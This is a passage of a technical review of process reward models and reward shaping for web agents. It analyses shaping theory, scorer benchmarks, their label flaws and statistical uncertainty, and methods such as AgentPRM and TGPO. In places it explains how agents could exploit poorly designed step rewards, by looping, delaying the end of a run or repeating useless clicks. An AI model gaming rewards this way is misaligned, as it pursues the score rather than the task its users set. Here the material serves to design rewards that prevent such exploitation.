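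The potential must also be zero wherever a run can end, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains, so the accumulated credit is taken back at the last step. For example, an agent at progress 0.50 might have to choose between stopping at 0.90, where it certainly fails, and trying something with a 20% chance of success that otherwise leaves progress unchanged. If it keeps its progress credit, stopping earns 0.40 and trying earns $0.2\times(0.50+1)=0.30$, so the agent does better by choosing certain failure. With a final potential of zero, stopping earns $-0.50$ and trying earns $-0.30$, so trying correctly scores higher.

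### Are process reward models a form of shaping?

Roitman calls PRMs "a direct application" of potential-based shaping and argues that shaping's guarantee makes PRMs a principled source of step rewards. In his example, the potential is the share of reasoning steps so far that are valid. This fits potential-based shaping if the agent receives the change in that share after each step. But the implementations he lists also include PRMs that score each step, and a step score need not be a difference of potentials.

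Web-Shepherd's score measures the level of progress rather than the change since the previous step, because completed items keep their credit. Adding it to the reward at every step would produce the rewards in the left-hand reward column of the loop table. Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning with Web-Shepherd for future work, so their paper provides no evidence of an agent exploiting the score in this way. They did compare scores across steps in another experiment, where the agent revised an action if its score was lower than the previous step's.

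*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards that a language model writes for an agent, and acknowledges that they carry no such guarantee. Repeated bonuses can favour longer runs or a delayed ending. Giving a bonus only once for each milestone stops the agent from collecting it again, but can still change which route the agent prefers.

Other recent methods do use differences. *TACO* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, scores each step by the change in a potential, which it estimates by probing how well the agent would do from its current state. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of attempts that pass through the same state. Neither method has the full guarantee. *TACO* presents the theorem as a soundness argument because its probe only approximates the value and its training procedure rescales the signal.

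Values themselves can be misused in the same way as progress. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best, whereas using $Q$ can produce a worse policy. The reason the advantage works is an identity known as the performance difference lemma. If $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, then

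$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

An agent rewarded with the advantages of a fixed policy $\mu$ is therefore maximising its real reward minus a constant. This is not true of $Q$, because $Q$ measures the expected return itself rather than how much a step changes it. An agent rewarded with $Q$ would receive about 0.9 for every step it spent in a state with a 90% chance of success.

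At a single step, though, $Q$ and $A$ rank the candidate actions identically, because they differ by $V(s)$, which is the same for all candidates. Shaping that subtracts current progress leaves the ranking unchanged for the same reason. In the worked example, subtracting 0.50 from both scores gives 0.01 for the scroll and 0.10 for the click, so the click still scores higher. Rewarding changes in progress removes the incentive to loop during training, but it doesn't help best-of-n selection choose an undervalued scroll.

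The potential has to predict later success to correct the ranking. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value of the best policy. In the example, that value is 0.94 before either action. After the scroll it is still 0.94 on average, so the scroll scores 0. After the click it is 0.34 on average, so the click scores $-0.60$. With this potential, the best action always scores zero and a mistake scores below zero, so the agent never has to look more than one step ahead.

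Nobody knows the true value function for a website. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) has the same problem in mathematics, and treats the ideal potential only as a model of a good step signal. How much of the benefit remains in practice depends on how accurately the values can be estimated.

### The policy that follows

The value of 0.94 for the scroll assumes that the agent will click the save button once it appears. Suppose it does so only with probability $p$, and otherwise clicks "Account" as before. The value becomes

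$$Q(\text{scroll})=0.8\,\big(0.95p+0.20(1-p)\big)+0.2\times0.90=0.34+0.60p.$$

If $p$ is zero, the scroll is worth exactly as much as the wrong click. A PRM that estimated this agent's values perfectly would correctly give both actions the same score, because this agent gains nothing from scrolling. The same scroll would be worth 0.94 to a better agent. So a PRM that learned its values from a weak agent may undervalue exploration when researchers use it with a stronger one.

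Training can sometimes get round this problem. Scrolling has an advantage of 0 under a policy that always clicks "Account". If the save button then appears, as it does on 80% of pages, clicking it raises the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.95, an advantage of 0.75. The two steps together therefore gain 0.60 on average, which is the full benefit of scrolling. The credit arrives one step late, but an agent that learns from the total can still learn to scroll, provided that it sometimes tries both steps in sequence. In best-of-n selection, however, scrolling and clicking "Account" are tied, so the agent may never see the save button.

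### The cost of estimating values

The direct way to estimate an action's value is to take the action, let the policy finish the task, and repeat. Each continuation is called a rollout. Xi and colleagues used this method as a baseline, with 16 rollouts from each step. If a run takes 20 steps and every rollout also finishes at step 20, labelling that run takes about 3,000 extra browser actions.

Sixteen rollouts are enough to distinguish 0.94 from 0.34, but not to detect small differences. If two actions have success rates of 50% and 55%, each needs roughly 800 rollouts before the expected gap is twice its standard error.

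The labelling rule can give two actions the same label even when their chances of success differ widely. Xi and colleagues' baseline used Math-Shepherd's rule, which gives an action the full score if at least one rollout from it succeeds. With 16 rollouts, a click with a 34% chance of success would get the full score in $1-0.66^{16}$, or 99.9%, of cases. The scroll would get it too, so both actions would almost always have the same label.

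Researchers cannot reset live websites, so sixteen rollouts from a "Place order" button could also place sixteen orders. AgentPRM avoids the extra rollouts by learning from the differences between its predictions at successive steps of ordinary runs.

Jia and colleagues proved that learning from final outcomes alone is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors that grow polynomially with the length of the task. This suggests that ordinary runs can contain enough information, but only if they include the relevant states and actions often enough (a condition called coverage). That condition is hard to meet for exploratory actions. If the agents that produced the data rarely scrolled, their successes and failures contain little evidence about what scrolling is worth.

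### Pages that look the same

The definitions of $V$ and $Q$ assume that the PRM receives the true state. On the web it receives a page, and identical pages can correspond to different states. For example, a settings page may look the same whether or not the server has saved the latest change. If the chance of success is 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other, and both are equally common, the best estimate from the page alone is 0.5, which is off by 0.4 in both cases. Methods that pool attempts by state, such as *PGPO*, have the same problem if they match states by appearance.

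Hidden information can also make a shortcut that Xi and colleagues use inaccurate. They calculate an action's advantage as its $Q$ minus the previous action's $Q$, which assumes that each action has only one possible result. In the worked example, clicking "Account" has a $Q$ of 0.34. If the save button turns out to be there, the chance of success rises to 0.90, and the shortcut attributes the 0.56 gain to the next action, even though it came from luck.

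Using the history of the run helps with both problems. *Agentic In-Context Learning* shows that shaping still preserves the best actions when the potential depends on the full history. The potential can then differ between two visits to the same page, so the shaping rewards around a loop no longer have to sum to zero. The total can be negative, as it should be if the agent has learned that a route is closed.

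The chance that a click will work can depend heavily on whether the agent has already tried it. Suppose 70% of buttons with a certain appearance work, and a working button responds to 95% of clicks. The first click on such a button has a 67% chance of doing something. If nothing happens, the button is probably broken, and a second click has only about a 10% chance of working. A PRM that scores the current page without the history lacks the information it needs to lower its estimate from 67% to 10%.

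## Tests on fixed choices between actions

Researchers can measure how often a scorer prefers the wrong action by turning steps from recorded runs into multiple-choice questions. The recorded action, taken by a person or an agent that completed the task, counts as correct. Other models propose four alternatives, which the researchers check and count as wrong. The scorer has to rank the correct action above all four. The test is easy to run because nobody has to operate a browser, and every scorer faces the same choices. However, the recorded action isn't always the one with the highest chance of success.

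### Four measures of accuracy

Two of the usual measures come from Kim and colleagues' work on Web-Shepherd. Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the correct action scores highest of the five. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which this happens at every step.

Zhang and colleagues use two others, which also work for a model like WebArbiter that only compares actions in pairs. Pairwise accuracy treats each step as four separate comparisons and counts the share that the correct action wins. Best-of-n accuracy is the share of steps at which it wins all four. For $N$ steps with correct actions $a_i^+$ and rejected actions $a_{i,q}^-$, where $\succ$ means "ranked above",

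$$\text{pairwise}=\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{4}\mathbf{1}\big[a_i^+\succ a_{i,q}^-\big],\qquad \text{best-of-}n=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{q=1}^{4}\mathbf{1}\big[a_i^+\succ a_{i,q}^-\big].$$

Suppose a task has four steps, and a scorer ranks the correct action first at three of them and second at the other. Its pairwise accuracy is 15 out of 16, or 94%. Its step accuracy and best-of-n accuracy are both 75%, and its trajectory accuracy is zero. Ranking the actions at random would give a pairwise accuracy of 50% and a best-of-n accuracy of 20%.

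### Web-Shepherd's near-perfect score

WebRewardBench, which Kim and colleagues released in 2025, has 776 steps from 220 tasks. Of these steps, 707 come from Mind2Web's recordings and 69 from WebArena, for which the researchers recorded the correct paths themselves. The rejected actions came from GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen models, and the researchers filtered them by rule and then by hand. These are the results on the WebArena part:

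| Scorer | Step accuracy | Trajectory accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, rating each action from 1 to 5 | 37.7% | 15% |
| GPT-4o with a reference checklist | 53.6% | 15% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B with its own checklist | 94.2% | 80% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B with a reference checklist | 95.7% | 85% |

The trajectory scores on this part are all multiples of 5%, which implies it has only 20 tasks. Web-Shepherd's best result is therefore 66 correct rankings out of 69, with one error in each of three tasks. With so few tasks, a true trajectory accuracy from about 64% to 95% is compatible with this result. On the larger Mind2Web parts, the same model had 80% to 86% step accuracy and 51% to 61% trajectory accuracy. Over all four parts of the benchmark, it averaged 86.1% step accuracy and 63.7% trajectory accuracy.

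How researchers extract a score also affects accuracy. When Kim and colleagues took Web-Shepherd's labels from a single response, its average step accuracy was only 67.4%, probably because three possible labels on a short checklist often produce ties. Using the label probabilities instead raised it to 79.2%, and averaging those probabilities over five responses raised it to 86.1%. However, averaging the plain labels over five responses gave 82.9%, so ties are unlikely to explain much of GPT-4o's 42-point deficit.

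### The fall on unfamiliar sites

Zhang and colleagues built a larger test, WebPRMBench, in 2026. It has 1,150 steps, including 707 from Mind2Web. That is exactly the number in WebRewardBench, so the two tests probably share those steps. To add other sites, the researchers used successful runs from AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent runs that experts had marked for success. They also drew the rejected actions from a wider range of models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives best-of-n accuracy:

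| Scorer | Mind2Web (707 steps) | WebArena (201) | AssistantBench (30) | WorkArena (212) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArbiter-7B | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 55.2% | 60.3% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% | 43.3% |

WebArbiter and Web-Shepherd were both trained on data from Mind2Web's sites and do much worse elsewhere. On WorkArena, Web-Shepherd scores only a few points above a random ranking. Excluding Mind2Web, WebArbiter's lead over GPT-5 shrinks from 9.1 points to 3.1.

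On WebArena steps, Web-Shepherd beat GPT-4o by 42 points in the first test but lost to it by 23 points in the second. A poor checklist can't fully explain the reversal, because Web-Shepherd did nearly as well in the first test with a checklist it wrote itself. The second test has different steps and a wider range of rejected actions, and in it GPT-4o compared two actions at a time instead of rating each one separately. Neither paper isolates the cause. The 95.7% score is safest to read as a result on those 69 choices, not as Web-Shepherd's accuracy on WebArena in general.

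Zhang and colleagues also trained several reduced versions of WebArbiter, all from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Mind2Web | WebArena | Average of the four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 42.8% | 42.8% |
| Correct verdicts only, without explanations | 60.9% | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 86.0% | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with written principles | 88.0% | 46.3% | 58.8% |
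| Explanations without principles, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 41.5% | 55.2% |
| Full WebArbiter method | 89.5% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Reinforcement learning alone more than doubled accuracy on Mind2Web but lowered it on WebArena. The version with the best Mind2Web score was slightly less accurate on WebArena than the untrained model, so high accuracy on familiar sites is weak evidence that a model has learned what makes an action useful. The full method's advantage elsewhere suggests that principles and worked comparisons help, although the versions tested don't isolate the effect of every ingredient.

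### Newer judges and scorers

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most recent comparison in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*. They left out the Mind2Web part because their training data came from the same sites. On the remaining three parts, average best-of-n accuracy was 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 64.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 68.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Their own scorer, SurfPRM, reached 68.3% with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which scored 64.0% before training. Averaged over the same three parts, WebArbiter-7B scores 69.6%, and a later version built on Qwen3-8B scores about 71%.

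These differences are too small to establish a ranking. AssistantBench has only 30 steps but counts for a third of the average, so an average near 70% has a standard error of about three points. Sonnet and Flash are mid-sized models, and larger current models may do better.

Mistakes in the labels may limit how high any model can score. Each step has four rejected actions, so if 5% of rejected actions were as good as the correct one, about 19% of steps would contain at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues had experts remove potentially valid alternatives, but they don't report how many remained. *PRO-CUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, acknowledges that rewarding agents for matching a recorded action has the same problem, because a valid alternative can receive a low reward.

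Another approach gives the scorer a prediction of what each action would do. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains a world model, which describes the page it predicts will follow an action. A judge receives this description and two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed a different action from the same starting page. The world model earns a reward if the judge matches the description to the page that followed the action.

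Adding these descriptions raised a Qwen2.5-7B scorer's average across all four parts of WebPRMBench from 55.8% to 72.7%. The scorer's training data and objective were otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that it had lacked information about consequences. Descriptions from an existing world model, WebWorld, raised the average to 67.6%.

It is less clear that this would correct the score of an undervalued scroll. The world model may earn the reward for a scroll by writing only "the same page, further down", which distinguishes the result from the page behind a link, without predicting that a save button will appear. The paper reports no separate accuracy for scrolls.

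In *Bel*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic kind of choice. The candidates were an agent's default action and eight sampled alternatives, so at some steps none was correct. They drew each proposed click on a screenshot and used Jev, a commercial decision model, to estimate the probability that the action was right. The agent switched from its default only if that action scored below a threshold and an alternative scored higher by a set margin. On recorded Mind2Web steps, this raised the accuracy of GUI-R1-3B, a small agent model, from 38.0% to 50.8%. Most of the gain on their main test sets came from clicks. Marking a click shows Jev what the agent would click, but a scroll has no such target, and Jev received it only as text with an unmarked screenshot.

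### Twenty correct rankings in a row

A small error rate per step adds up over a long task. If errors are independent and the chance of a correct ranking is $p$ at each step, the chance of $n$ correct rankings in a row is $p^n$. For 20 steps, about the median length of the hard tasks in Kim and colleagues' training data,

$$0.86^{20}\approx0.05,\qquad 0.957^{20}\approx0.42.$$

A scorer with Web-Shepherd's average step accuracy would get through a 20-step task without an error about one time in 20. Even at Web-Shepherd's best accuracy, it would do so less than half the time.

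The agent could still complete some of the other tasks. The second-best action is often harmless, such as clicking a search box before typing in it, and an agent that opens the wrong page can usually go back. Suppose only one ranking error in five does lasting damage. At 86% accuracy, the chance of such an error is then 2.8% per step, and the agent gets through 20 steps without one in about 57% of cases ($0.972^{20}$).

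Assuming independence can also lead to overestimating how well the scorer will perform. A scorer that undervalues a scroll will probably do so again if the agent returns to the same page, so one bad ranking can start a loop. The fixed tests can't show this because each question continues from the correct previous action, whatever the scorer chose.

### Nineteen scrolls

Neither benchmark tests delayed payoff much. WebRewardBench averages about 3.5 steps per task, which leaves little room for an action whose benefit comes many steps later. Tasks this short could include a scroll that reveals a button at the next step, but scrolls are rarely the correct action in WebPRMBench. They make up 19 of its 1,150 correct actions (1.7%) and 166 of its rejected actions (3.4%).

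If every step counted equally, a scorer that ranked every scroll last would therefore lose at most 1.7 points of accuracy. It might even gain accuracy, because only about one in ten candidate scrolls is correct, compared with one in five candidate actions overall. As a result, a mild bias against scrolling would be hard to distinguish from good judgement on this test.

Some clicks, such as opening a menu or a login page, also have a later benefit, so WebPRMBench must contain more preparatory actions than the 19 scrolls. But it doesn't mark these preparatory clicks, and Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy for them.

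The test's correct paths probably leave out much of the exploration, because they come only from runs that completed the task in the fewest steps, and reviewers cut any remaining detours. A person who already knows where the save button is can take the shortest path, but an agent new to the site may have good reason to look around. In the earlier worked example, scrolling first was clearly the better choice. But on the one page in five where the save button was behind the "Account" link, the shortest path would start with that link, so the test would count scrolling as a mistake.

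The same editing removes failed attempts. No correct path contains a click that did nothing, so WebPRMBench rarely, if ever, tests whether a scorer favors repeating one. A scorer could do very well on the benchmark and still give a high score to the same useless click five times in a row.

### What the training data counted as wrong

The scorers' training data has similar gaps. Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter both learned from the WebPRM Collection, which Kim and colleagues built from 851 human-recorded tasks on 50 websites. Their rule for rejecting a language model's alternative action depended on what the person had done:

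- If the person scrolled, any candidate of a different type was wrong.
- If the person clicked, a candidate was wrong if it had a different target and wasn't equivalent to the click.
- If the person clicked a box or typed in it, doing the two in the other order was not wrong.

The rule for scrolls, the most relevant here, counts every click as wrong at a step where the person scrolled, even a click on a link that would also have led to the goal. On its own, this should teach a model to favour scrolling. But a different scroll never counts as wrong at such a step, so the model gets no direct comparison between scrolling down to the button and scrolling up, away from it. At steps where the person clicked, a scroll can count as wrong even if it would have added only one step.

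A model trained on these labels could learn which pages people tend to scroll on without learning what a scroll is likely to reveal. That would work on familiar layouts but fail on a page that looks complete when the save button is further down. This plausibly explains the address task, but nobody has tested it by retraining Web-Shepherd with different rules.

The checklists may add to the problem. Kim and colleagues wanted coarse subgoals that would apply to different routes through a site, and their prompt for judges that write checklists excludes "minor or unnecessary steps (e.g., scroll, hover)". This is sensible for a list of milestones, but it means a scroll can earn credit only as progress towards a subgoal.

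Peng and colleagues checked 100 rejected actions from WebArbiter's training data by hand and found that 30 were mislabeled, because they were valid alternatives. They also found that only 24% of the pairs compared two actions of the same type on elements that existed on the page. In many of the others, a model could identify the rejected action by noticing that its element number was missing from the page, without considering what either action would achieve.

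Peng and colleagues built their replacement data from the same human recordings. They mapped which page elements people had used and in what order, then chose rejected actions from other elements on the same page. This raised the share of closely matched pairs to 75% and, in a sample of 100, reduced the number of valid alternatives to 12. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 51.3% best-of-n accuracy after training on about 10,000 of the new pairs, and 43.5% after training on a similar number of WebArbiter's.

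For scrolling, though, the new data may replace one bias with another. Peng and colleagues never use a scroll as a rejected action, so a scroll is the right answer whenever it appears. A model could learn to prefer any scroll to any click, even when the page is already at the bottom. Their results don't show better judgement about scrolling either. A scroll has no target element, so a choice between a scroll and a click is never closely matched. On test choices that weren't closely matched, the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off at about 51%, whichever data they used.

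The data includes some examples of bad repetition. In 166 of the 9,821 pairs, the rejected action repeats an earlier one, and in another 86 it leads back towards a place the person had already been. These pairs make up 2.6% of the data. Peng and colleagues don't report whether including them made the scorer better at rejecting repeated actions.

### How to test for delayed payoff directly

A direct test would label actions using rollouts instead of recorded paths. Researchers would choose a step on a site they can reset, then run the same agent after each candidate action to estimate that action's value.

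The test would then compare two groups of steps. In one group, the most valuable action completes a subgoal immediately. In the other, it only reveals information or opens a route, as the scroll does in the address task. The gap in value between the best and second-best actions should be about the same in both groups, so that neither is easier overall. If a scorer finds the best action less often in the second group, it is undervaluing delayed payoff. The test should also include scrolls and hovers that reveal nothing, so that a scorer can't do well by favouring exploration everywhere.

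A test with 100 steps in each group would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%, which would be about three standard errors. With five candidates per step and 16 rollouts per candidate, the test would take 16,000 agent runs, which is expensive but feasible on self-hosted sites.

Parts of such a test already exist. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* includes 7,730 decision points, each with several recorded actions and the page that followed each action, but its labels don't give the agent's later chance of success. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) provides ten self-hosted websites whose responses follow a known, deterministic model. On these sites, researchers could calculate how many steps remain after each action and check whether a scroll brought the agent closer to the goal before any subgoal was complete.

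## Whether step scores help agents finish tasks

Researchers test whether better scores lead to more finished tasks by letting a scorer choose an agent's actions on working websites and counting the successes. A higher success rate shows that the scorer helped, but not that it became better at valuing actions whose benefits come later, because the same gain could come from avoiding broken links or stopping at the right time. Showing that improvement requires changing only how the scores account for the future, and few experiments do this.

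### The searches on WebArena-Lite

In 2025, Kim and colleagues tested Web-Shepherd on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, using best-of-n selection with five candidate actions at each step. The task counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Scorer | GPT-4o-mini as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% (39 tasks) | 31.5% (52) |
| GPT-4o-mini judge, no checklist | 15.8% (26) | not reported |
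| GPT-4o-mini judge with checklist | 24.2% (40) | 26.7% (44) |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.1% (53) | 37.0% (61) |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.5% (57) | 39.4% (65) |

With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, the agent finished 17 fewer tasks when the judge with a checklist picked its actions than when Web-Shepherd 8B did, although both picked from the same kind of candidates. Sampling more actions therefore doesn't fully explain Web-Shepherd's gain.

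A poor scorer can make an agent worse by overriding the policy's preferred action, sometimes in favour of one the policy rarely proposes. This can do more harm to a strong policy. Even Web-Shepherd 8B reduced the number of GitLab tasks GPT-4o completed from 18 to 15 out of 32.

In Kim and colleagues' other experiment, GPT-4o-mini revised any action that scored lower than the previous one. Web-Shepherd's written feedback raised the success rate from 23.6% to 27.9%, a gain of seven tasks. The rule would also trigger a revision when a useful detour, such as leaving a page to log in, lowered the score.

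### WebArbiter's higher numbers

Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 40.5% with GPT-4o-mini and 47.0% with GPT-4o when WebArbiter chose the actions. These are averages over the five sites, whereas Kim and colleagues' totals are averages over tasks. WebArena-Lite has 46 shopping tasks and 21 Reddit tasks, so each Reddit task counts more than twice as much as each shopping task in an average over sites.

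The two groups also seem to have used different numbers of tasks. WebArbiter's success rate on map tasks was 38.46%, which is 10 out of 26, but Kim and colleagues had 31 map tasks. All of Zhang and colleagues' own results fit a 155-task version with the same split that Dihan and colleagues used for WebOperator. They copied the results for Web-Shepherd and for no scorer from Kim and colleagues. Both kinds of average are shown here:

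| Policy | Scorer | Average over sites | Average over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.3% | 34.5% (57 of 165) |
| GPT-4o-mini | WebArbiter-7B | 40.5% | 40.6% (63 of 155) |
| GPT-4o | Web-Shepherd 8B | 40.7% | 39.4% (65 of 165) |
| GPT-4o | WebArbiter-7B | 47.0% | 46.5% (72 of 155) |

Neither the averaging method nor the missing tasks make much difference. Even if WebArbiter had failed all ten missing tasks, it would have finished 38.2% and 43.6% of 165 tasks, more than Web-Shepherd with either policy.

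The groups disagree about whether a GPT-4o-mini judge harms GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues found that the judge reduced GPT-4o's successes from 52 to 44. Zhang and colleagues report a small improvement, from 31.9% to 33.0% averaged over sites. But they compared their own run with the judge to Kim and colleagues' run without one, so a different task set or agent setup could have produced the improvement.

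### How much could be chance

For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ tasks, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{165}}\approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

at a rate of 30%. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 5 points if the runs are independent. Web-Shepherd 8B's gain of 10.9 points with GPT-4o-mini is then about 2.2 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of a real improvement. The harm from the judge, at 4.8 points, is only about one standard error. WebArbiter's lead over Web-Shepherd is a little more than one with either policy.

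The true uncertainty may be smaller because the runs share most of their tasks. Web-Shepherd's net gain of 18 tasks would be very convincing if it came from 18 new successes and no new failures, but much less so if it came from 38 new successes and 20 new failures. The published totals don't show how many of each there were.

Differences between agents can also be larger than differences between scorers. Dihan and colleagues' simplest GPT-4o agent used no scorer and finished 47.7% of the 155 tasks, slightly more than GPT-4o finished with WebArbiter choosing its actions. Prompts, available actions and model versions all vary between papers, so only comparisons within one paper are much use for judging a scorer.

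### AgentPRM: promise and progress

Xi and colleagues released AgentPRM in November 2025. Unlike Web-Shepherd, it directly predicts an action's value, which they call its promise. Progress is the change in promise from one step to the next. If $M_t$ is the prediction for the action at step $t$ and $\hat Q_t$ is its training label, AgentPRM minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(M_t-\hat Q_t\big)^2\Big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\big)^2\Big],$$

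with $\beta=1$. The first term penalises errors in promise, and the second penalises errors in progress.

Suppose typing a name has a label of 0.5 and the scroll that follows has a label of 0.6. One model predicts 0.6 and 0.7, and another predicts 0.6 and 0.5. Both are off by 0.1 at each step, so the first term is the same for both. The second term, the progress term, is zero for the first model and 0.04 for the second, because the second model predicts that scrolling lowers the chance of success when it raises it. The progress term therefore discourages a scorer from treating a useful scroll as a setback.

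To get labels, Xi and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each training task and used temporal-difference learning, which updates a prediction partly from later predictions in the same run. Without discounting, their formulas give an action $n$ steps before the end of a run the label

$$\hat Q_t=\lambda^n r+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\lambda^k M_{t+k},$$

where $r$ is the final reward and $\lambda=0.95$. The label is a weighted average of the outcome and the model's own predictions from that step onwards.

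For example, a scroll two steps before the end might have a current prediction of 0.30, and the next action 0.80. The scroll's label is then 0.96 if the run succeeded and 0.05 if it failed. Training on successful and failed runs moves the scroll's prediction towards its average label, so the prediction rises if runs that include the scroll usually succeed. For an action 20 steps before the end, the outcome has a weight of only 0.36, so the label is less sensitive to one lucky or unlucky run but depends more on predictions that may be wrong.

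Labelling by rollouts used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent moves objects and unlocks doors. For agents that search the web for information, *ARBOR* describes rolling back to each step and repeating the searches as prohibitive.

Xi and colleagues tested AgentPRM with beam search. At 4×4, for example, the agent keeps four partial runs, tries four actions from each, and keeps the four results with the highest scores. They compared it with an outcome reward model and with a process value model, which assigns a run's final reward to its individual steps. These are the results with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, as the policy:

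| Task | Scorer | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Outcome model | 51.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| | Process value model | 50.5 | 59.0 | 54.5 |
| | AgentPRM | 61.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | Outcome model | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.7 |
| | Process value model | 72.7 | 84.9 | 89.1 |
| | AgentPRM | 84.4 | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft | Outcome model | 38.1 | 41.2 | 43.3 |
| | Process value model | 39.1 | 40.2 | 44.3 |
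| | AgentPRM | 47.4 | 51.5 | 56.7 |

The figures are success rates, except BabyAI's, which are average rewards. In TextCraft, the agent crafts Minecraft items from ingredients. Without a scorer, the same policy trained on expert runs reached 46.0, 67.4 and 29.8 on the three tasks.

In the largest WebShop search, AgentPRM led by 21.5 points, which is about three standard errors with 100 test tasks. Choosing among complete runs also worked, and WebShop success rose from 64.5% with 8 runs to 74.0% with 64. However, both methods need many attempts or several copies of the site, which is easy in a simulated shop but not when each run might place a real order.

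More search can lower success if the scores are poor. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the policy, success on WebShop fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the search guided by the outcome model grew from 2×2 to 8×8. This may be because a larger search is more likely to find an action that the outcome model overrates.

Xi and colleagues also trained a version without the progress term, and it did worse with every sampling strategy they tried. That comparison isolates the benefit of learning progress but not the benefit of counting delayed payoff, because the version without the term still predicts future success. The process value model is also trained on final outcomes, so no scorer in the experiments counts only immediate progress. The large gain on TextCraft may reflect delayed payoff, since an agent there must gather ingredients before it can craft anything. On WebShop, the limit of six rounds leaves little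 room for a long delay between an action and its payoff.

The labelling comparison has a similar problem. In the 8×8 search on WebShop, AgentPRM's labels led to 76.0% and labels from rollouts led to 70.5%. But the rollout labels also followed Math-Shepherd's rule that a step gets the full score if any rollout from it succeeds, so the difference may come from that rule rather than from the use of rollouts.

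AgentPRM also improved agents more steadily than the other scorers in reinforcement learning on BabyAI and TextCraft. Xi and colleagues used its score at the final step as the reward for the whole run, so the result doesn't show what an agent would learn from a reward at every step.

### TGPO: counting the distance that remains

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TGPO*, trained web agents on recorded runs. If every action gets its run's final label, the same click on the same page can count as right in one run and wrong in another. They found such conflicts at a rate of 38.7% in their runs on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites, and 27.0% in runs on C-WebShop, their own set of 50 shopping tasks on Taobao.

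To remove the conflicts, they merged runs into a tree. Two steps become one point in the tree if their page addresses match and either the screenshots are identical or the agent has taken the same effective actions since reaching that address. The tree shows which actions led towards the goal and how many steps remained. Each action then receives the reward

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{red}}+\alpha\,\frac{L_{\min}}{d(s_0\to s_t)+\min_g d(s_t\to g)}.$$

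The fraction is the subgoal reward. $L_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest route to the goal, $d(s_0\to s_t)$ is the number of steps taken so far, and $\min_g d(s_t\to g)$ is the fewest steps still needed. $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if a vision-language model confirms that the action had the expected effect, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the browser can execute the command. $R_{\text{red}}$ is −1 if the agent has returned to an earlier state. The researchers set $\alpha$ between 2 and 5.

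In the profile task from the first section, the shortest route takes five steps. After the scroll at step 3, two steps remain, so the subgoal reward is $5/(3+2)=1$. If the agent instead clicks "Account" and loses the new name, it has to go back, type the name, scroll, save and reply, so the reward is $5/(3+5)=0.63$. The scroll gets full credit before anything is saved, which it would not get from a checklist. With $\alpha=2$, the scroll's total reward is 4, while a click that does nothing at the same point gets $0+1-1+2\times5/6=1.67$.

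Chen and colleagues can calculate the distance from a page only if some recorded run continued from that page to the goal, so the formula can't score actions on a new website. The penalty can also wrongly apply to a click that saves a setting without changing the page's appearance, because the click may look like a return to the same state.

Chen and colleagues used the rewards to pair a better action with a worse one at each point in the tree, then trained the policy to prefer the better action. They weighted each pair by the difference in reward divided by the standard deviation of the rewards at that point. This should emphasise important decisions, but if a point has only two recorded actions, the ratio is the same however large the difference is, so the weight can't distinguish a critical choice from a trivial one.

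On Online-Mind2Web, with Qwen3-14B as the agent, they report:

| Training | Success | Steps per run | Redundant steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 12.79 | 3.31 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.8% | 11.73 | 2.76 |
| KTO, with whole-run labels | 27.1% | 11.94 | 2.90 |
| KTO, with labels from the tree | 34.4% | 10.98 | 2.42 |
| DPO, with labels from the tree | 34.0% | 11.53 | 2.88 |
| TGPO | 38.4% | 10.71 | 2.52 |

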